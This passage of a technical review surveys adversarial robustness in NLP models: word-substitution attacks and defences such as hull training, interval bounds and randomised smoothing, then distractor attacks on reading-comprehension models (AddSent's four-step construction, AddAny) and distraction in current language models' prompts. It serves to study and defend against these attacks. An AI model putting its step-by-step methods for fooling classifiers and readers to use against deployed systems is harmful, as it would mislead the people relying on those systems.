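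In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) projected real word vectors onto a plane and compared the three shapes there. On average, the hull had 29.2% of the area of the smallest box containing all the substitutes, and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball containing them. The difference is probably much greater in the original 300-dimensional space, because the hull of a word and eight substitutes spans at most eight dimensions.

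If the score is linear, it reaches its highest value on a hull at one of the words, so a point in the hull can fool the classifier only if one of the words does too. Neural networks are not linear, so a point halfway between two words can fool a network even when neither word does.

### Training inside the hull

The defence that Dong and colleagues built on the hull is called adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC). It writes each perturbed vector as a weighted average of the vectors $v_j$ of the word and its substitutes:

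$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

The attacker can set each $a_j$ to any value, because the softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The vector therefore stays inside the hull without needing to be projected back. Sato and colleagues also weighted neighbouring words, but their weights produced a small step away from the original word, while these can move the vector all the way to a substitute.

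For each batch, the training program takes ten gradient steps on the $a_j$ to change the model's prediction as much as possible. It then updates the model to lower the ordinary loss plus four times the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and perturbed vectors.

"Sparse" refers to a penalty on the attacker for mixing many words. The penalty is proportional to the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_j \log w_j$, which is 0.69 for an even mixture of two words and only 0.06 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. It therefore pushes the perturbed vector towards an actual word. Dong and colleagues tested the penalty on a convolutional network trained on IMDB, using the genetic attack and PWWS, which replaces words one at a time, starting with those that matter most to the prediction. The penalty raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack and from 61.6% to 75.7% under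 PWWS.

The main comparison used 1,000 IMDB reviews, and the defences that need a list of substitutes had the same list as the attacker.

| Training | LSTM, unaltered text | LSTM, genetic attack | LSTM, PWWS | Convolutional network, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% |
| Real substitutes, chosen by gradient as in HotFlip | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% | 51.2% |
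| Box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% |
| Hull | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% |

The hull models did best under every attack shown, but the rows differ in training method as well as shape. The box models were trained to lower a mathematical bound on the worst loss, whereas the ball and hull models were trained on perturbations found with gradients. The hull's lead over the box is 14 points on the LSTM and three on the convolutional network.

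The ball may have failed because it was too small. Dong and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 1 around each word and reported the best result. They normalised the vectors first, and if neighbouring words were as far apart as in the normalised vectors of Miyato and colleagues, the ball contained no substitutes.

Much of the hull's protection appears to come from the word vectors themselves. The perturbed vector is an average of the substitutes' vectors, so each update adjusts all of them together. Dong and colleagues took the vectors from a trained LSTM, froze them, and trained a new LSTM on top with no other defence. It kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with GloVe vectors, a widely used pretrained set. A convolutional network with the same frozen vectors kept 71.9%. Training had probably brought substitutes so close together that any classifier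 would treat them alike. If so, the protection would be weaker for substitutes missing from the list.

On BERT, hull training raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### A larger ball on BERT

In the same year, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite ranking in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They fine-tuned BERT with ten existing defences and ran the same attacks on all of them. They also added FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB, the multi-step method that Zhu and colleagues had designed as a regulariser. FreeLB++ takes more steps and no longer confines the perturbation to a small ball.

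Without the projection, the number of steps still limits the radius of the region. Each step has a fixed length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps the perturbation is at most about $t\alpha$ long. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The extra steps make training much slower.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered text and under two attacks, TextFooler and the attack that uses BERT's own suggestions for hidden words.

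| Defence on BERT | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, masked model | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Hull (ASCC) | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Small ball (FreeLB) | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% |
| Larger ball (FreeLB++) | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% |

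On IMDB, FreeLB++ beat every other defence under all three attacks Li and colleagues ran, and it also improved accuracy on unaltered text. On AG News, it was clearly the best defence under TextFooler but did slightly worse than the original FreeLB under the masked-model attack. The best defence there was RanMASK, which averages the model's predictions over copies of the text with random words hidden and kept 49.5% accuracy.

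The size of the region explains much of the gain over FreeLB. In a separate test on AG News, increasing FreeLB's radius from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 36.1% and then to 45.8%. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed near 95%. At a radius of 1 the limit no longer had any effect, because the steps were too short to reach it. As the number of steps increased, accuracy on unaltered text peaked at five steps and accuracy under attack peaked at 30. Li and colleagues suggest that very large perturbations produce examples too unlike the original text to be useful.

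The hull did poorly partly because its synonym list differed from the attacker's. Li and colleagues argue that a defender cannot dictate which synonyms an attacker uses, so they built the attackers' and defenders' lists from different sets of word vectors, and the lists only partly overlapped. When they gave ASCC the attacker's list on AG News, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.2% to 39.0%, still well below the 51.5% of FreeLB++, which uses no list.

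The two studies also used different attacks and text settings, but these seem to matter less. Dong and colleagues' genetic attack left an undefended BERT with 16.4% accuracy on IMDB, and TextFooler left it with 10.3%, so the attacks are similarly strong when there is no defence. With ASCC, accuracy was 70.2% under the genetic attack and 19.4% under TextFooler. A shared list is the most obvious reason for this difference, although the gain of 11 points on AG News suggests that it isn't the only one.

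Training on perturbed vectors therefore protects against replaced words, and a plain ball can be enough if it is large. But under TextFooler, even the best of these BERT classifiers got about half of the texts wrong. The hull did better in the LSTM experiments with a known list, but no experiment here varies the shape while keeping the radius, training method and list the same.

### Interval bounds

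None of these defences rules out a successful attack that nobody has tried. Under the substitution rules in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ versions, too many to check one by one. Their method instead proves, for some reviews, that no version can change a correct prediction. The certified accuracy is the share of all test texts with such a proof. True robustness lies between this figure and the accuracy under an attack limited to the same substitutions.

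The method, interval bound propagation, starts from the box and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. To find the lowest value, it does the reverse. In the "dull" and "boring" example, $x$ and $y$ both range from 0 to 1, so the score $x + y - 1.5$ ranges from −1.5 to 0.5.

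The intervals then become the inputs of the next layer. Where the network applies a function that never decreases, applying it to both ends of the interval gives the new bounds. LSTMs also multiply two uncertain values, and the smallest and largest possible products are always among the four products of their end points. At the last layer, the method certifies the text if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. It cannot certify "dull", because the upper bound of 0.5 is above zero. The method can fail to certify a safe text in this way, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

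Intervals get looser from layer to layer because they don't record how values depend on each other. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ each range from 0 to 1. One unit computes $p = x + y$, which ranges from 0 to 2, and another computes $q = x - y$, which ranges from −1 to 1. If the next layer adds them, the method gives a range from −1 to 3. The sum is $2x$, which ranges only from 0 to 2, because $p$ and $q$ can't both reach their maximum for the same input.

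Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, avoided some of this looseness in the first layer. They passed the vectors for each single replacement through that layer and drew the intervals around the results. In the example, both words give −0.5, so the method certifies "dull". To cover up to three replacements, they moved the vectors for each altered text three times as far from those of the original. This works because making three replacements at once is the same as averaging three single replacements, each moved three times as far.

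The bounds are of little use for a normally trained network. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for a convolutional network trained this way. They therefore included the upper bound on the loss in training, so that the network learned to keep the intervals tight, and gradually enlarged the boxes as training went on. They also let the network transform the word vectors before drawing the boxes, so that substitutes could move close enough together to fit in a small box. Without this transformation, certified accuracy on held-out reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

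| Model trained on the bound | Dataset | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | IMDB | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | IMDB | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Summed word vectors | SNLI | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The two accuracies are so close that the bounds can hardly be much tighter for these models. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. The convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and Jia and colleagues found that the network no longer fitted even its training data well.

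Huang and colleagues worked with short sentences from film reviews, for which they could try every permitted combination of up to three changes. With typos, a model trained on HotFlip examples was 74.9% accurate under HotFlip but only 25.8% accurate in this exhaustive test. A model trained on the bounds was 73.1% accurate in both tests. With synonyms, the accuracy of the adversarially trained model fell much less, from 76.8% under HotFlip to 74.6% in the exhaustive test. This is probably because a sentence had at most 5,136 synonym combinations, compared with 1.4 million combinations of typos, so an attack was less likely to miss the worst one. The model trained on the bounds reached 76.5% in the exhaustive test but was 3.3 points less accurate on unaltered sentences.

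All these networks had few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Smoothing over synonyms

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for BERT by treating the model as a black box. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word in a text at random with one from a set of related words, classifies many such versions, and takes a majority vote. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier defined by this vote, not to the original model.

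The guarantee rests on how much the random versions of two texts overlap. Let $P_x$ be the set from which the method draws replacements for word $x$. If an attacker swaps $x$ for a synonym $x'$, the method draws from $P_{x'}$ instead. Let $o_x$ be the share of $P_x$ that also belongs to $P_{x'}$, for the synonym with the least overlap. Then an attacker who may replace every word can change the vote share of any label by at most

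$$q = 1 - \prod_{i} o_{x_i}$$

where the product runs over the words of the text. The prediction is safe if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q$, because the attack can lower one share by $q$ and raise the other by $q$.

If only two words have synonyms and the overlap is 0.9 for each, $q$ is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. The correct label must lead by more than 0.38, so a vote of 75% to 25% is enough. If ten words each have an overlap of 0.9, $q$ is 0.65, and no lead is large enough. A certificate for a 239-word review in which every word has synonyms would require an average overlap above 99.7%.

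Ye and colleagues get such high overlaps by linking words in chains of synonyms. When a chain has no more than 100 words, the method draws from the whole chain, so all its words share the same set and their overlap is 1. For longer chains, it draws from the 100 nearest words. When they raised this limit to 1,000, a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews fell from 88.1% to 67.5%, and its certified accuracy fell from 81.2% to 65.1%. Chains can link words with very different meanings. In the lists of Jia and colleagues, following every chain to its end would put 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

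With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35%. The calculation uses a random sample of versions, so each certificate holds with high confidence, such as 99%, rather than certainty. On Amazon reviews, the same approach with a convolutional network reached only 24.9% certified accuracy, though interval bounds reached at most 14.0%.

Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each paper chooses its own list. The interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.7% of IMDB reviews in tests by Ye and colleagues, but 74.2% in the original paper. The 2022 work on causal intervention certified 76.45% on IMDB and reported a result about seven points lower for the next-best method, which is far below the 87.35% in *SAFER*.

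These proofs also all assume that the attacker uses only replacements on the list. When Li and colleagues attacked SAFER using TextFooler and a different list, its accuracy on IMDB fell to 39.5%. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the attacker could use words it didn't cover, and Li and colleagues averaged the model's scores instead of counting votes. On AG News, counting votes raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. They warn that much of this gain may come from hiding information, because a lopsided vote barely changes when the attacker tries one more word, so the attacker can't tell which replacements are helping. Giving SAFER the attacker's list while still averaging scores raised accuracy from 31.8% to only 46.6%.

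### Limiting how fast the output can change

More recent work limits a network's sensitivity directly. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix $M$. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the rate at which output $i$ can change with input coordinate $j$, anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. If a replacement changes the input by $\delta$, then

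$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|.$$

For "dull" and "boring", both rates are 1 and $\delta$ is $(-1, 1)$, so the formula allows the score to change by 2 in either direction. The score actually stays the same because the two movements cancel, but the formula leaves out their signs. In this example the bound is even looser than the box. The bound is mainly useful in training, where the program adds the sum of all the entries of $M$ to the loss. For a bidirectional LSTM, each pass over IMDB takes 25 seconds with this method, compared with almost five minutes when training on interval bounds.

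That LSTM kept 89.6% accuracy on unaltered reviews. Its accuracy was 77.8% under the genetic attack, 76.8% under PWWS and 84.3% under a third search method, particle swarm optimisation. With hull training, accuracy was 84.3% on unaltered reviews and 76.8%, 74.2% and 75.5% under the same three attacks. In these tests, the new method was therefore about five points more accurate on unaltered text and one to nine points more accurate under attack. Bouri and Saoud also applied the method to S4, a newer type of sequence model, but its accuracy under the attacks was only 43% to 53%.

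They describe the 84.3% as certified robust accuracy, but it is the accuracy under one attack. The formula could yield certificates, but the matrices cover only a single LSTM step, S4 step or convolutional layer. A certificate for a whole classifier would have to combine the bounds for all its steps and layers.

For BERT on IMDB, Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 84.4% for Text-CRS, a more general smoothing framework from 2024, and 45.3% for FreeLB++. This ranking is doubtful because the FreeLB++ figure matches that of Li and colleagues, who let TextFooler change at most 10% of the words, while Bouri and Saoud used the attack's default settings on 500 reviews. Bouri and Saoud also list 9.5% for SAFER, whereas Li and colleagues found 39.5%.

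Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, meaning how quickly the rates of change themselves change. Their guarantee adds a second term to the earlier one:

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|$$

where $T_{ijk}$ bounds the second derivatives. They say that this gives tighter guarantees, but the formula itself can't be tighter. The first term is already a valid bound on its own, and the second is never negative. A bound on curvature would help if the first term used the actual rates of change at $x$ instead of their highest values anywhere. Any improvement must therefore come from the effect of the penalty on training, which may well make the network smoother.

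The headline result is 90.7% certified accuracy on Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, which is 23.4 points above the growth bound matrix. But certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered text, which was about 73% on this dataset in the 2025 experiments. The improvement implies a score of 67.3% for the growth bound matrix, exactly the earlier convolutional network's accuracy under the particle swarm attack. The 90.7% was therefore probably measured under attack too, perhaps as a share of the texts that the model first classified correctly.

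### Negation, sarcasm and the shape of paraphrases

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) argue in *The King is Naked* that robustness to word substitution is too narrow a goal, and that models certified for it still fail on negation and sarcasm. They propose aiming instead for semantic robustness, which means that a model handles these the way a person would. A certificate for "The film was good" may cover "The movie was good", but it doesn't show that the model will correctly classify "The film was not good" or a sarcastic "Good luck staying awake".

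Jia and colleagues had already conceded part of this, calling their kind of robustness "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language. A model that changes its prediction when "film" is replaced with "movie" has failed a basic test, even if it handles sarcasm well. This is a good reason to test substitution first, as long as the substitutes leave the correct label unchanged. It is a weaker reason to train for robustness to substitution regardless of the side effects, because a defence that merges words to pass the test may lose distinctions the model needs elsewhere.

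Certifying whole paraphrases would be harder, since a paraphrase can change the order and number of words. Some recent work therefore represents each sentence with a single vector. In *LAG-XAI* (2026), the vectors of true paraphrases were 44° apart on average, which is a distance of 0.75 for vectors of length 1. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly 90° apart, or a distance of 1.41, so a ball large enough to contain a typical paraphrase reaches about halfway to an unrelated direction. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) tests whether flat or curved surfaces better describe small clouds of sentence vectors. If the clouds are curved, their convex hulls will contain points away from the surface, which may cause false alarms like those the box causes for words.

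*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a check that covers negation as well as synonyms. The user supplies one list of edits that preserve a text's meaning and another of edits that change it, such as adding a negation or swapping a name. The check compares the largest distance that any meaning-preserving edit moves the sentence vector with the smallest distance that any meaning-changing edit moves it. If a rewording that preserves meaning moves the vector by 0.75 and a negation moves it by only 0.4, the text fails, because no ball centered on the original vector can include the rewording and exclude the negation. As with synonym lists, passing the check guarantees nothing about edits on neither list.

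## Machine reading: added sentences and perturbed passages

A model that is insensitive to changes in wording may also be insensitive to changes that matter. Machine reading is a good task for finding this mistake, because an attacker can leave the passage intact and add a sentence about something else.

### How a reading model answers, and how F1 scores it

A reading model based on BERT answers a question by picking the stretch of text from token $i$ to token $j$ with the highest product $p_s(i)\,p_e(j)$ of start and end probabilities. If "John" has a start probability of 0.7 and "Elway" an end probability of 0.8, the answer "John Elway" scores 0.56. The start probabilities of all tokens sum to 1, as do the end probabilities, so the tokens of an added sentence compete with the right answer for probability.

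The usual score, F1, gives credit for partly correct answers. Precision $P$ is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer, recall $R$ is the share of the correct answer's words that the model found, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model selects "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. An answer that shares no words with the correct one scores 0. Benchmarks average F1 over all questions and usually report it out of 100. People score about 91 on SQuAD, the Wikipedia dataset. The best system in 2017 scored 84.7, which made the task look nearly solved.

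### Too sensitive or too stable

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that these systems understood what they read. They distinguished oversensitive models, which change their answer when the meaning has stayed the same, from overstable models, which keep their answer when the meaning has changed. A model is oversensitive, for example, if swapping a word for a synonym flips the label it gives a film review.

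Suppose the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880. The sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" would answer it, but "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" would not, because it is about another person and another year. An overstable model treats both sentences as answers and responds "Chicago", even if the passage states that Tesla went to Prague.

Overstability here means that the model still uses the added sentence even though someone has altered the words that made it relevant. This can change the model's answer, but the correct answer is still "Prague", so the result is an adversarial example in the usual sense.

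### Building a distractor

The main attack, AddSent, turns the question into a false lead in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with others that have similar word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to change, the attack gives up on that question.
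2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26 types. The false answer here is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

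The attack adds each approved sentence to the end of the passage in turn and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. A simpler version, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen approved sentence, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words. At each position in turn, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that lowers the expected F1 most. This can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the model's output probabilities. The result is gibberish, so it cannot contradict the answer. AddCommon works the same way but does not try the question's words.

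### From 75 to 36

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on two recurrent models, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single network and as an ensemble. The table gives F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions.

| Attack | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
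| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

AddAny cut average F1 to about 7. AddSent was then tested on twelve more published models that had not been used in designing it. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the best model scored only 46.6. AddSent's sentences also worked fairly well on models other than the one they had been chosen for. AddAny's word sequences were much more specific to their target model. Those generated for the BiDAF ensemble cut its F1 to 2.7, but the single Match-LSTM still scored 48.8 on them.

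People did far better, though their scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent. Much of this drop occurs because the attack keeps the worst result for each question. If each reader gets 5% of questions wrong by chance, at least one of five readers will be wrong on any given question about 23% of the time. With AddOneSent, which makes no selection, people scored 89.2. Under AddSent, people chose words from the added sentence in only 27.3% of their errors, compared with 96.6% for the models. In a check of 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, only one added sentence could pass as a real answer to the question.

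The pattern of failures suggests that the models were matching words. Of the questions the ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% had four consecutive words in common with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions. AddSent always changes at least one word, which leaves few words for the distractor to share with a short question.

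*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) measured how much each word of the question contributed to a model's answer. Attacks tended to succeed when they altered a word with little or no influence on the answer, and to fail when the added sentence lacked an influential word. One failed attack worked once the added sentence kept the word "Australia".

*Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2019) tests the opposite case, in which the added sentence gives the answer. It uses RACE, a set of four-option English exam questions, and combines each question and its correct answer into a statement placed at the end of the passage. Five models, including a version of BiDAF, scored between 41.8% and 44.1% without the statement and between 42.1% and 44.9% with it. Even when the statement replaced the passage, no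 model scored above 56%. SQuAD models follow a sentence that resembles the question, but adding one barely changed these models' scores. The training data probably explains the difference, since SQuAD's answers are usually in sentences worded like the question, while many RACE questions require inference.

### Retraining on distractors

The obvious remedy is to train on passages with distractors. Proper adversarial training would run a new attack on the current model for every batch, which is impractical when an attack needs crowd workers. Jia and Liang therefore generated one uncorrected distractor for each training question in advance and retrained BiDAF on the original and altered passages together. F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while F1 on ordinary passages fell by less than a point.

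Then they moved the distractor to the beginning of the passage and used a new list of false answers, so that "Jeff Dean", for example, became "Charles Babbage". The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar names.

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both shortcuts by inserting the distractor at a random place and drawing false answers from all the answers of the same type in the training set. Passages with distractors made up 20% of the training data. Their model was a stronger version of BiDAF.

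| Training data | No distractor | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor at random | First, with new false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Position was the more important shortcut. A model trained with random positions but the fixed list of false answers still scored 73.7 in the last test. Marking which question words had synonyms or antonyms in the passage, and which passage words had them in the question, raised F1 under AddSent to 78.9 and restored nearly all of the ordinary score. In about a third of the remaining errors, the model's answer came from the distractor. Nearly two-thirds of the errors were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor.

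So the failure of the first retraining did not mean that these models couldn't learn the difference. But every test in the table uses a distractor made from an altered question and a false answer, so the results don't show how the model would handle distractors built another way.

### Perturbing the vectors of a reading model

Researchers can also train reading models on perturbed word vectors, using the same gradient step as for a classifier. They must also choose whether to perturb the passage, the question or both, because the two play different roles.

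Wang, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *A3Net*, perturbed only the passage side of a recurrent model, using the Chinese dataset WebQA. Perturbing the vectors of the passage's characters raised the share of correct answers from 75.5% to 76.6%. Perturbing a later layer, where the network has already combined the passage with the question, raised it to 76.8%, and doing both raised it to 77.0%. Random noise raised it only to 75.9%, so most of the gain depended on the direction of the perturbation, as in text classification. The researchers did not test distractors.

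Three later papers did. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, used the larger version of BERT and perturbed the vectors of all tokens in both the question and the passage. They also used unanswerable questions from a later version of SQuAD as unlabelled text for virtual adversarial training.

In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced the perturbations earlier, applying virtual adversarial training during the second half of BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia and then fine-tuning on SQuAD as usual. Each perturbed step takes about 1.5 times as long, so they also gave an ordinary BERT extra pretraining for a fair comparison.

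Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, objected that the standard method perturbs each occurrence of a word independently. In their version, all occurrences of a word in the passage share one perturbation, and those in the question share another.

The table gives F1 for all three.

| Model | Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
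|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, large | Ordinary | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| BERT, large | Perturbed fine-tuning | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| BERT, base | Ordinary | 88.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| BERT, base | Longer ordinary pretraining | 89.6 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| BERT, base | Perturbed pretraining | 90.8 | 60.4 | 69.8 |
| RoBERTa, base | Ordinary | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa, base | Each occurrence perturbed separately | 92.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
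| RoBERTa, base | One perturbation per word, separate for passage and question | 92.3 | 64.7 | 73.6 |

Every gain on ordinary SQuAD came with a gain against distractors. The gains on AddSent were larger in points, but scores there also had much more room to improve. Perturbed fine-tuning removed about an eighth of BERT-large's shortfall from a perfect score on ordinary SQuAD and only a sixteenth on AddSent, which is why the 2019 paper concluded that the method does little against distractors. In two other cases the gains were roughly proportional. Perturbed pretraining removed 12% of the shortfall on ordinary SQuAD and 10% on AddSent, compared with the longer ordinary pretraining, and the shared perturbations for RoBERTa removed 9% and 12%.

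Even the best model in the table loses almost 28 points when a distractor is added, whereas Wang and Bansal's training on varied distractors left a gap of less than seven. Perturbed training never covers this attack, because no ball around a passage's vectors contains the same passage with another sentence attached. It also trains the model to keep its answer when the vectors move, which is of no obvious use for telling NBC from ABC. This did not make overstability worse, perhaps because the perturbation was so small, only 1% as long as the input vectors in the 2019 experiments on SQuAD.

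Perturbed training probably helps against distractors because it improves reading comprehension in general. Yang and colleagues grouped questions from the later version of SQuAD by how many rare words the questions and their passages contained. Perturbed training raised F1 by 0.9 in the group with the fewest rare words and by 2.2 in the group with the most. Ordinary training updates the vectors of rare words less often, so those vectors may benefit most from the additional training.

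### Unrelated text in the prompts of current models

Current language models often answer from documents that a search system has found and placed in the prompt. Some of those documents will be irrelevant or wrong, so models get distracted even without an attacker. The tests below don't reuse AddSent, so they don't directly measure progress since 2017. They suggest that the strongest models now lose little accuracy when the added text is plainly unrelated to the question. Larger losses remain when the text resembles the question or contradicts what is true.

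Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added one of three kinds of text to the tasks in eleven benchmarks: a random document, a random chat history, or a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. They filtered out distractors that helped with the task. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with random chat histories and 38.3% with the written distractors. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to a model's worst results, and it includes tasks such as using software tools. Two of the benchmarks are closer to machine reading because their questions require facts from several documents.

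| Model | Benchmark | Nothing added | Random document | Distractor resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Musique | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Musique | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

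Random documents hardly affected Gemini, but distractors that resembled the question lowered its score by about 50 points, more than the 39 points the 2017 models lost under AddSent. The other two models did not always follow this pattern. On MultihopRAG, DeepSeek-R1 did worst with a random document, and gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points to either kind of text.

Results from newer models are consistent with the earlier findings on unrelated text. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about real-world networks in prompts of up to 922,000 tokens, most of them filler. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no clear difference in performance between filler made of essays, computer code or Wikipedia articles. The test compared only kinds of filler, so it doesn't show whether the models would do better with none.

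A single unrelated sentence can measurably reduce the accuracy of smaller models. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied this effect inside five open models from 2019 to 2024. Putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's score for "Berlin", although the added sentence suggests no other city. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, the units that compute a transformer's weighted averages. These heads normally draw on the question, but they shift some of their weight to the unrelated sentence when it is present. Their support for "Berlin" weakens mainly because less of it comes from the question. Blocking about ten heads (roughly 1% of the total) from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, and the models could still use helpful text.

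### Text that resembles the answer

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how much related text it takes to mislead a model. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that contained the answer and many that did not, and varied the share $p$ of the latter that were on the same subject as the question. Much of the drop in performance came as $p$ rose from 0 to 10%. For Qwen2.5-7B, on one set of questions, this increase caused 58% of the total drop.

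Their explanation is that passages compete for a fixed amount of attention. In a long prompt, the attention on the passage with the answer is approximately

$$\alpha(p) \approx \frac{1}{a} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + p\,(b/a - 1)}$$

where $a$ measures how strongly the other passages would compete if none were related to the question, and $b$ how strongly they would compete if all were. In one of their examples, attention fell by 76% when 10% of the passages were related. That corresponds to a ratio $b/a$ of about 33. Making all the other passages related would then lower attention by 97%, so the remaining 90% of them add only 21 points. The formula also explains why filtering out half of the related passages helps so little: the model recovers substantially only when almost none are left.

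A distractor can also be too similar to the right sentence for the test to be fair. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a numeric code in a long prompt. Its accuracy stayed at 100% with up to 100 distractors that had a different label, such as "backup code", but fell almost to zero when the distractors repeated the right sentence with a different number. If only the number differed, a person could not tell which code was right either, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the model reads.

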